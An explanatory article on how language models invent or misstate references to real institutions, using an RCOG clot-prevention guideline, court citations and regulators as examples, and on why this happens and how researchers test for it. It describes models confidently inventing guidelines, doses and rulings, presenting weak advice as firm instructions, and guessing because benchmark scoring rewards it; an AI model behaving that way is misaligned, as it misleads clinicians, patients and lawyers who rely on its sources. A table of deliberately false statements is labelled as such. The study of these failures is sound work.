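# Language models fabricating references to real authoritative institutions

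## What a fabricated reference to an institution is

A language model is a computer program that writes text a fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Training produces a huge set of numbers rather than a library of the documents used. Some products search the web or a collection of documents before they answer. Without that step, the model generates the name of a guideline the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, without looking it up.

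Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it reads as fact but is false or has no support in any source. *More than a third of medical references generated by some AI platforms* (Royal College of Surgeons of England, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for references to sources that do not exist, some of them credited to bodies such as the Mayo Clinic. This narrower sense excludes references that name a real guideline from a real college but give the wrong dose or present a suggestion as an order. A reader who checks only that the guideline exists will miss these errors.

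### The parts of a reference

An institutional reference is a statement that a named real body issued a particular document, ruling or recommendation, or set a particular dose. A full reference has six parts: the issuer, the document, the place in the document, the content, how strongly the issuer put it forward, and whether it still stands. Writers often leave out several of these, and readers assume what is missing.

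The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the British professional body for those specialties, is a convenient example. Pregnancy raises the risk of a clot forming in a vein, and a clot that travels to the lungs can kill. RCOG's guideline on preventing these clots, *Reducing the Risk of Venous Thromboembolism during Pregnancy and the Puerperium* (2015), lists low-molecular-weight heparins, a family of injected anticoagulants, as the drugs of choice and gives preventive doses by body weight. For a woman weighing 50 to 90 kg, the suggested dose of enoxaparin, one of these drugs, is 40 mg a day.

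The issuer is the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG). The document is Green-top Guideline No. 37a, third edition, April 2015 ("Green-top" is the College's name for the series). The place is the dosing table in section 8, on page 24 of 40. The content is a drug, a weight band, an amount, a frequency and a purpose, which is to prevent a clot rather than treat one. On force, the College writes that the doses "are only suggestions".

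Checking whether the guideline is current takes more work, because the document itself can't show that. The April 2015 edition of 37a appears to be current, although RCOG planned to start a review in 2018 that could have produced a newer one. MAMA Academy's *Current Guidelines*, a list whose links a British pregnancy charity checks each quarter, still gave the 2015 edition in November 2026. NHS England's *The Maternal Care Bundle* (2026), a set of standards from the body that runs the public health service in England, also treats 37a as the approach to follow from a woman's first full antenatal appointment. Both sources are second-hand, and RCOG is the final authority on which edition is current.

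### How each part can be false

Any of these parts can go wrong while the others stay right. Every statement in the middle column below is false.

| Error | False statement | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Invented document | FALSE: "Green-top Guideline No. 37c, *Heparin Dosing in Pregnancy* (2021), suggests 40 mg of enoxaparin a day at 80 kg." | The dose is right and comes from 37a. There is no 37c. |
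| Invented content | FALSE: "Guideline 37a suggests 60 mg of enoxaparin a day at 80 kg." | RCOG suggests 60 mg for women of 91 to 130 kg. |
| Invented content, taken from another body | FALSE: "Guideline 37a suggests 40 mg of enoxaparin a day for every woman under 100 kg." | The dividing line at 100 kg is NHS England's. |
| Overstated force | FALSE: "The College requires 40 mg of enoxaparin a day at 80 kg, and doctors may not depart from it." | The College suggests the dose and leaves the decision to the doctor. |
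| Outdated reference | FALSE: "The College's current guideline on preventing clots in pregnancy is the 2009 edition." | The 2015 edition replaced it. |

An invented document is a guideline, judgment, article or notice that an answer names as a source but that does not exist. The made-up 37c is a mild case because the dose happens to be correct, so the patient may come to no harm. But a pharmacist who tries to confirm the dose will find nothing, and a tester who marks only the dose will score the answer as right. The fabrication rate is the share of checked references that name invented documents, and it depends on what the checkers count. For instance, the Royal College of Surgeons of England reports a figure for references that were "fabricated or unverifiable", which may include real documents that nobody could trace.

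Invented content is a statement, quotation or figure that an answer credits to a real document that does not contain it. A figure can be invented content in this sense even if another institution published it. For example, NHS England has standard doses for women at high risk of a clot very early in pregnancy, before the first full appointment. It presents them as a complement to RCOG's doses, which are for a different stage of pregnancy. NHS England uses a single dividing line at 100 kg, whereas RCOG uses five weight bands. At 95 kg, NHS England's dose of enoxaparin is 40 mg and RCOG's is 60 mg. At 80 kg, NHS England's dose of tinzaparin, a related heparin, is 3,500 units and RCOG's is 4,500. Neither body is mistaken, but an answer that credits one body's figure to the other is false, and at 95 kg the error changes the enoxaparin dose by 20 mg.

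An unsupported citation points to a real document that does not back the claim beside it, though the claim may well be true. For example, RCOG covers the diagnosis and treatment of an existing clot in a separate guideline, 37b, so an answer that cites 37a for treatment cites the wrong document even if the advice is sound. The wording of a real document sometimes makes this error more likely. Guideline 37a describes its dosing table as covering "prophylactic and therapeutic" doses (for prevention and for treatment), but the table lists only preventive ones.

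An outdated reference presents a document as current after its issuer has replaced or withdrawn it. The 2009 edition of the clot guideline had a slightly different title, and a reader who searches for that title will find that the edition did exist. An old guideline may still be current, as the 2015 edition apparently is after more than eleven years. MAMA Academy also records that a 2023 international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome has replaced Green-top No. 33, and that a guideline from British haematologists has replaced No. 22, on anti-D injections. Changing the year would not correct a reference that cites the College for current advice on those subjects, because the issuer would also be wrong.

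The last kind is overstated force, where an answer presents real content as more binding or more certain than its issuer did. To spot it, a reader has to know what power the issuer holds and how certain the issuer was.

### Courts, regulators and colleges

A language model's answer can present a real court ruling as having far more authority than it has, because not every ruling, or every part of one, binds other courts. In England and Wales, every lower court must follow the Supreme Court, and the High Court must follow the Court of Appeal. A county court's decision settles the dispute between the parties but binds no other judge. In the United States, a federal appeals court binds the trial courts in its own region, while courts elsewhere may find its reasoning persuasive or ignore it. Even when a judgment is binding, other courts must follow only the reasoning that the result depends on,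 not the judge's passing remarks.

Regulators make rules under powers that a legislature gave them, and they can enforce those rules with fines or the loss of a licence. They also publish a lot of nonbinding guidance, often alongside the rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority marks the provisions of its handbook with letters, R for a rule and G for guidance, and the US Food and Drug Administration heads its guidance documents with a notice that the recommendations are nonbinding. A summary that omits the letter or the notice leaves out whether the text is binding.

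A medical college has no comparable power over treatment. RCOG describes its guidelines as "an educational aid to good clinical practice" and leaves the "ultimate judgement" to the doctor, who has the patient's details and knows the options. It contrasts them with employers' protocols; a doctor who departs from one of those should record it in the patient's notes. A college's guideline can still matter a good deal in court. In an English negligence claim over treatment, the judge asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what the doctor did, and a guideline is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Lawyers mean roughly this when they say that guidelines inform the standard of care.

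Some bodies fit none of these descriptions neatly. NHS England makes hospital trusts with maternity services responsible for implementing its whole bundle by March 2027. This duty falls on organisations and includes reporting to their boards, which is much more than a college can ask for. An answer that merges the bundle with guideline 37a therefore misstates how binding the guidance is, as well as the dose.

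### How guidelines grade their advice

Guideline writers also show how sure they are. RCOG rates evidence on a scale that starts at 1++, for the best randomised trials and reviews of such trials. Level 2 covers studies that compare groups of patients without randomising them, level 3 covers case reports, and level 4 covers expert opinion. RCOG uses these levels to give each recommendation a letter. An A requires high-quality trial evidence that applies directly to the patients concerned, while a D rests on level 3 or 4 evidence or on extrapolation from middling studies. A tick marks a "good practice point", which is based only on the clinical experience of the group that wrote the guideline.

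The evidence on clots in pregnancy is limited. RCOG cites a systematic review which concluded that the randomised trials were insufficient to base recommendations on, and the evidence for most of the risk factors it lists is at level 2+. RCOG states that its doses for obese women "are not evidence-based", and that in one British study some overweight and obese women developed a clot in the lung while taking the dose meant for women weighing 50 to 90 kg. An answer that gives RCOG's dose of 80 mg of enoxaparin for a woman of 140 kg, and adds that the dose rests on strong evidence, gets the dose right but still fails as a reference because it misrepresents what RCOG says about the evidence.

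RCOG's letter grades describe the evidence. Many other guideline bodies use a scheme called GRADE, which rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel may recommend something strongly on poor evidence if the danger of doing nothing is grave, or only weakly on good evidence if sensible patients would choose differently.

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested whether a model preserves these distinctions. They took 59 statements from four European bowel guidelines. By their counts, ten were strong recommendations on low-quality evidence and seven were weak recommendations on better evidence, so a recommendation's strength does not always match the quality of its evidence. In December 2025 they presented each statement to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a short clinical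 case and asked for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists then judged whether each answer's content agreed with the guideline and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

The content agreed in 54 of the 59 answers. The wording suited 38 of the 44 strong recommendations but only 5 of the 15 weak ones, which the model tended to phrase as firm instructions. Maida and colleagues call this "guideline overselling" and distinguish it from hallucination because the recommendation itself is real. When they told the model to consider the strength and the evidence and word its answer to match, the number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56. That second prompt came close to telling the model what the judges wanted, and fifteen weak recommendations, with one answer each, are too few to establish a rate.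 But the gap between strong and weak recommendations is wide enough to take seriously, and checking only the content would have missed it.

### How judgments and articles are identified

An identifier is a code meant to point to one document. British courts give each judgment a citation that is called neutral because it belongs to no publisher. NHS England's advice on consent mentions the "McCulloch ruling", whose neutral citation is [2023] UKSC 26, meaning the United Kingdom Supreme Court's 26th judgment of 2023. Paragraph numbers identify the exact passage. American lawyers mostly cite printed volumes. *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case in which lawyers filed invented rulings, has the citation 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, meaning volume 678 of the third series of the Federal Supplement, starting at page 443.

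Journal articles usually have a DOI, or digital object identifier. The surgical study that the Royal College of Surgeons of England publicised has the DOI 10.1308/rcsann.2026.0021. The part before the slash belongs to the publisher, which chooses the rest. Guideline numbers are less precise. "37a" identifies a guideline's place in the College's series but not its edition, so it needs a date beside it.

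All these codes follow a visible pattern that anyone can imitate. Changing the last digits of a neutral citation produces one that looks just as valid, though it may lead to a different case or to none. A real code can also appear with the wrong title. The form of an identifier is therefore poor evidence that the reference is correct.

### False sources from users, and forgeries

A false reference in a model's answer may have come from the prompt. Suppose a user writes that a nonexistent "Guideline 37c" sets a certain dose, and asks for a patient leaflet based on it. A good model would question the guideline. A model that simply repeats it has failed to challenge an error, but has not invented one. If the model adds a page number or a quotation from 37c, it has fabricated those details. Testers who want to measure invention therefore need to record what the prompt already contained.

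Forgery requires a person who knows that the source is false and means to deceive someone with it. Such a person may use a language model as a writing tool to draft a fake court order or safety notice. Most fabricated references involve no intent to deceive. Someone asks a question, gets a false source in reply and passes it on in good faith. If that person learns that the source does not exist and uses it anyway, they are no longer acting in good faith.

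## Why language models invent rulings and guidelines

Most fabricated references come from the ordinary training of language models, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next fragment. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Post-training turns the result into a chatbot and can also teach it to admit ignorance. After pretraining, a model can write a convincing citation to a document that doesn't exist, and post-training often fails to stop it.

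### Learning the form but not the facts

A language model can learn the format of UK Supreme Court neutral citations from the many examples in its training text, but it can learn that the number for *McCulloch* is 26 only from text about that judgment. Similarly, the words "Green-top Guideline No." appear on hospital websites, in leaflets and in journal articles, while RCOG's dose for a woman of 91 to 130 kg appears in far fewer places. A trained model can therefore give a high probability to the right kind of number without giving the correct number a higher probability than similar ones. If someone asks for the citation, the model still writes a number because that is the most likely continuation.

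Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured this with academic papers because their citations are easy to count. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the references that matched a real paper, those to more heavily cited papers tended to be closer to the real record (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count).

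The model needed much more repetition to get some details right than others. In the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors improved steadily as citation counts rose. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year had no measurable link to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model produces a year when research on the subject was active instead of recalling the paper's own year. This is a conjecture, and the pattern comes from one model and 100 references. If the pattern carries over to institutional guidelines, models should usually get the issuer and subject right, and the number, edition, page and dose should go wrong first.

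Invented references are often blends of real ones. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, it invented a 2010 article with some real researchers' surnames, the opening words of a real title and the name of a real journal. Even for a paper on generative adversarial networks with more than 19,000 citations, the model gave the right authors but a title that reads like a survey of the field. Blending could also explain an answer that attributes NHS England's dose to RCOG, since the two bodies publish similar figures for the same drugs, though Niimi did not test guidelines.

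### Obscure subjects

If rarity in the training text causes these errors, models should make more of them on obscure subjects. Comparisons within a single study are more useful for testing this, because fabrication rates vary too much between studies to compare directly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) gives a range of 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how the testers asked.

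*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) summarises two studies. Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o on mental health topics and found that it fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, compared with 28 to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than 30% of GPT-3.5's economics references did not exist, and that reliability fell as requests became more specialised.

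Naser also ran a much larger test, with ten models and four academic fields. All ten models fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" references than when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. This fits the explanation, because fewer training documents mention a recent paper. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naser's pooled rates for the two wordings, 74.1% and 55.0%, are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of only 56.8% for the worst model. The direction of the gap still matters for institutional references, because the newest edition of a guideline, like a recent paper, tends to be mentioned in fewer training documents.

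When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that the request for citations causes the fabrication. That conclusion doesn't extend to institutional references, because the software counted only text with features such as a journal name, a DOI or a volume and page number, and would have missed a sentence saying that the College advises 60 mg.

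Obscurity doesn't explain everything. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested models that search the web and counted the cited web addresses that failed to open. The share ran from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, which roughly fits the expectation that failures are more common in obscure subjects. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in health care and medicine, which is not an obscure subject, at 17.4%. Some of those addresses used to work, so the figure partly reflects pages that have moved or disappeared. None of these studies controlled how often a document appeared in the training text, so the link between rarity and invention is only a correlation.

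### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a pretrained model makes certain errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that respond to questions and can say they don't know.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict from other facts. A stranger's birthday is the standard example, and a court's docket number is nearly as arbitrary. The argument starts from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the observations in a large sample are of things that appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of something new is also about 20%. A well-trained model reproduces the frequencies of its training text, so it makes statements about unseen facts at about that rate. Nothing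 in its training separates the true version of such a fact from the many false ones, so nearly all of these statements are wrong.

In the version by Kalai and colleagues, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With a billion training examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point. The model's error rate on birthdays must then be at least 19% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method gets close to this limit, so the limit can't be raised much.

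Kalai and colleagues argue that language models invent things as a result of being fitted to text. They reject, as a statistical explanation, the popular view that models do so because they write one fragment at a time and run into sentences that have no true ending. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next fragment, so writing in order adds no errors by itself.

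The proof doesn't make fabrication inevitable in a finished chatbot. It assumes that the training text has no errors and that each question has exactly one right answer, drawn at random. It also applies only to models whose probabilities still match the text, and post-training disturbs that match. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it gave answers from a fixed list and said "I don't know" to everything else.

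Kalai and Vempala also say that their result gives no statistical reason for models to invent articles and books. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes, so its title rarely appears only once in the training data. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model has to store a great deal besides titles. The same reasoning should hold for a well-known guideline or a leading case.

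So the formula explains invented content better than it explains invented documents. A single cell of a dosing table, or the docket number of a minor order, could easily appear only once in the training text, while the title of guideline 37a appears many times. This is an inference, since neither paper counted how often such details appear.

### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has some chance of being right. For example, a model with a 10%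 chance of being right about a dose averages 0.1 points by answering and 0 by abstaining.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The tester picks a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

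p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the model has a 40% chance of being right. Its expected score from answering is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so abstaining is better. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score from answering under four marking schemes.

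| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy when answers are marked only right or wrong, and that such marking is common. Their claim that this marking keeps fabrication going in finished models is plausible, since developers compete on these scores, but it remains a conjecture. They did not train matching models with and without such marking and compare how often each invented something. If the claim is right, giving a model a search tool won't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than declining to answer when the search finds nothing.

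### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in six fields, including health and law. It measures guessing with a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, answers 5 in part and abstains on 15, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although it got only a fifth of the questions wrong.

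The leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most computation per answer. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. At that time, Google's models had lower rates at high effort, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate drops to 4% at medium effort.

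A model can answer many questions correctly and still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, at 79%, and the best net score, at 67. The net score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, the model gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%, and a model that abstained on every question would score a perfect 0%. Readers therefore need the accuracy as well as the hallucination rate to work out how often a model's answers will be false.

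Models can guess less without any loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51% at maximum effort, against 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no drop in accuracy. Those figures come from an older set of questions, so they can't be compared with the later ones. They fit the view that guessing depends partly on how developers train a model, not only on what it has learned.

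Some marking schemes have begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these 3,000 questions a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and a low hallucination rate a further 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly, one more guess improves its score only if the guess has better than about a two-in-three chance of being right. This weighting discourages guessing substantially, but only on this part of the index. The figures measure a general readiness to guess at facts, and models could invent guidelines or rulings at a higher or lower rate.

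### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Post-training teaches models to decline some questions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how this works inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

The researchers first tested the model on which sport a man called Michael Batkin plays. When they gave it only the opening words of a sentence about him, without the usual conversation format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked as a user, it declined to answer. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When they asked about Michael Jordan instead, features linked to familiar people and known answers suppressed this group, and the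 model replied that he plays basketball. To check that these features caused the behaviour, the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. The model then named a sport, apparently at random.

The researchers next asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name one. For Karpathy, the features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising the name seems to have been enough to weaken the refusal, even though the model had no reliable memory of what he had written.

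This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and saw the answers change. But it comes from a few examples in one model, which is now old. Some interventions had to be very strong, and one, switching on the "unknown name" features, did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers say they have found only part of the mechanism. Another group's experiments, on subjects such as athletes and films, also found internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names that affect whether a model declines.

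"Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists" is a very familiar name in medical text, as is "Supreme Court" in legal text. If familiarity with a person can suppress a model's refusal to answer, familiarity with an institution might do the same when the question concerns a guideline or ruling that the institution never produced. This is a natural inference, but there appears to be no published test of the mechanism on institutions.

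This would also explain how obscure subjects can produce more invented references even though the model declined to name a paper by the less famous researcher. The risk may be greatest when a question pairs a famous institution with an obscure detail, because the name suppresses the refusal and the training text contains too little to answer correctly. To test this directly, researchers could ask about documents that do not exist and vary only how well known the supposed issuer is.

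## How to test a model for fabricated references

To test a model for fabricated references, a researcher asks it a set of questions, looks up every source the model names, and reports how many don't exist. Small choices in this procedure can change the result severalfold.

Researchers have run such tests since at least 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics. According to Naser, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. In 2024 Aljamaan and colleagues introduced the Reference Hallucination Score for medical chatbots, a weighted combination of several kinds of error. The models in these studies are now obsolete, but newer studies still use their methods.

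*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) adapts the 2024 score and is a good worked example because it describes each choice. On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. Of the 300 references, 165 (55.0%) had an error and 85 (28.3%) did not exist. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. These were references to journal articles, so some steps need to change in a test of institutional references.

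### Choosing the institutions and questions

One expert picked the ten topics in the neurocritical care study, without balancing well-studied and little-studied subjects. That keeps the questions realistic, but the results may not hold for other topics. Someone testing institutional references can do better by listing the issuers that matter to users and drawing documents at random from each issuer's register. The sample should include obscure documents and recent editions, since models probably reproduce these least accurately.

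The test should include some questions that have no true source. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, a 2026 benchmark on Saudi data protection law and its European counterpart, the GDPR, includes trap questions whose correct answer is that no such provision exists. It also includes questions with a false premise, such as whether Article 20 governs breach notification, when it actually covers moving personal data between services. Trap questions are easy to mark because any provision the model cites is wrong. False-premise questions should be counted separately because the error starts with the user.

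A test that uses only made-up items would make the models look more reliable than they are. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and some made up. The models were more likely to decline when the item was made up, and did worse on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure real item to encourage a guess.

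The user's apparent role also affects how many institutional references there are to check. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, found that 30.0% of answers to clinicians named the US Food and Drug Administration, compared with 13.9% of answers to people asking for themselves. For NICE, which writes national clinical guidelines in England, the figures were 7.3% and 0.5%. A tester who writes every question as a patient may need hundreds of answers to collect a few references to NICE.

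### Memory-only or with search

A memory-only test shows what a model does when it can't look anything up. It's easier to repeat because changes to the web don't affect it, and any invented document comes from the model rather than a bad search result. But many people now use products that search, and a memory-only test may greatly overestimate how often those products fabricate references. Seifi and Seyfi ran a memory-only test by switching off browsing in the ordinary paid web versions of the three chatbots and telling the models to answer from training data alone.

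Search changes the mix of errors as well as their number. Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions and found that failures in the reference itself fell from 38.6% of claims without search to 7.0% with it. Content failures, where the source did not fully support the claim, fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. When a model has search, a test that checks only whether sources exist would therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

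A model's memory still matters when it can search. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models with search on 931 known papers, and their accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower on recent papers than on popular ones.

The tester also has to confirm that the model searched. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models through a third-party service, with the service's search and reasoning options turned on for half the runs. With the options on, the average rate of invalid references barely changed, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. Xu and colleagues warn that those options may not have activated the AI companies' full search tools, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of search. The safest design is to run the same questions with and without search and log what the model retrieved.

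### Abstention and the wording of the prompt

Many tests require a fixed number of references. This makes models easy to compare, because each supplies the same number to check, but it also pushes them to invent references. Xu and colleagues told each model to return exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, with no apologies and no empty list. A model that can correctly cite only six suitable papers would have to make up the rest to comply. Seifi and Seyfi asked for exactly ten references and also told the models not to fabricate any, so such a model could not have followed both instructions.

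Letting the model abstain brings the test closer to what a careful user would want, though it doesn't add to the model's knowledge. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on recalling American case citations from memory. Explicit instructions about uncertainty reduced some of the confident fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate. For institutional references, the main test should tell the model that "I know of no such document" is an acceptable answer. A second run without that sentence would show how much of the fabrication comes from pressure to answer.

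Other details of the prompt matter too. Seifi and Seyfi asked for articles from 2020 or later, which probably raised the fabrication rates they measured, since Naser found more fabrication when the prompt asked for recent work. Xu and colleagues named a representative paper in each prompt. In the field of artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 was invalid, and most combined parts of the papers named in the prompts.

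A control prompt can also mislead. The models gave no formal citations in response to Naser's control questions, but the prompt had told them not to cite specific papers, authors or references. The result shows that the models followed this instruction, not that they cite only when asked.

The tester should choose the wording of the prompts before seeing any results, and record it with the date, model version and settings. Seifi and Seyfi started a new session for each topic and kept the first answer, whatever its format. New sessions matter because mistakes can carry over within a conversation. When Fan and colleagues asked models research questions in three-turn conversations, between 4% and 20% of a model's incorrect first-turn references reappeared in later turns. A test of long consultations should include several turns, but the tester can't treat each turn as an independent question.

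### Checking against the issuer's own register

Seifi and Seyfi searched for each reference in PubMed, Crossref and Google Scholar, and followed its DOI if it had one. Those services suit journal articles but lack many guidelines, safety notices and court judgments, so a tester who relies on them will count real documents as fake. The tester should look for such documents in the issuer's own register, such as a college's guideline list, a regulator's archive or an official database of judgments. The search should include withdrawn documents, because an outdated reference is a different error from an invented one.

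An automatic search for invalid references can produce mostly false alarms. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in published computer-science papers as possibly invalid, but 16 research assistants who spent a month checking them by hand found that only 29.2% were. Another 51.4% were valid, and 19.4% were non-academic sources such as websites and code repositories. When the same software flagged references written by models, a manual check of a sample found it right in 392 of 400 cases. It did much better because about half of the models' references were invalid, whereas invalid references were so rare in the published papers that false alarms outnumbered them.

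A missing entry in a register proves that a document doesn't exist only if the register is complete. In one case, Xu and colleagues went through the full proceedings of a 2021 conference to confirm that a cited paper was not there. When the register has gaps, the tester needs a third category for references that can't be confirmed or ruled out. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, uses one. It checks each cited section against a collection of statutes and leaves out any citation that can't be checked this way, such as one to a royal decree missing from the collection. Fan and colleagues count a source that their system can't trace as a failure, unless the cause is technical. Their rule prevents a model from avoiding failure by giving vague citations, but it also penalises citations of real documents that are hard to find. For institutions with patchy archives, the Thai approach is fairer,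 provided that the tester also reports how many references were left out.

### Scoring

In the neurocritical care study, a fully accurate reference scored 0, one with a minor slip such as a misspelled author name or a wrong page scored 1, one with a wrong title, author, journal or year scored 2, and a complete fabrication scored 3. After a practice round, two specialists independently scored all 300 references without being told which model had written each one. They agreed on 286 and settled the other 14 by discussion. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

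Two raters cost twice as much as one, but with only one you can't tell how much the scores depend on that person's judgment. Hiding the model's name from raters guards against favouritism, though it may not have worked perfectly here. DeepSeek-V3 usually supplied identifiers and the other two models often left them out, so a rater could have guessed the model.

The four-point scale covers only bibliographic details, so a real article can get a perfect score of 0 even if it has nothing to do with the claim it is cited for. This is a serious gap for institutional references. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, of the 5,140 legal provisions cited by 15 models, 1.6% did not exist and 45.2% were real but did not support the claim. A test of existence alone would have passed more than 98% of these citations, although only 53.2% were correct.

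The tester should mark separately whether the document exists, whether it is current, whether it contains the statement, and whether the answer presents the statement with the right force. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) partly does this, with separate codes for fabricated, misrepresented, irrelevant and vague citations. Its codes also cover misquoted guidelines and agency statements.

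Using a model as the judge saves time, but such judges vary widely in quality. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were real. The average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Fan and colleagues built a system that fetches and reads the cited source. It matched human annotators on 97.0% of judgments about whether the reference was right and 87.9% of those about content. The two humans agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. That comparison used ten answers about research papers, so a tester who relies on such a system for guidelines or rulings should first check a sample by hand.

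### Choosing the denominator

A fabrication rate can change a lot depending on what the tester divides by. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Among the responses in which it did give a reference, the rate was:

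10.2% ÷ (1 − 0.521) = 21.3%

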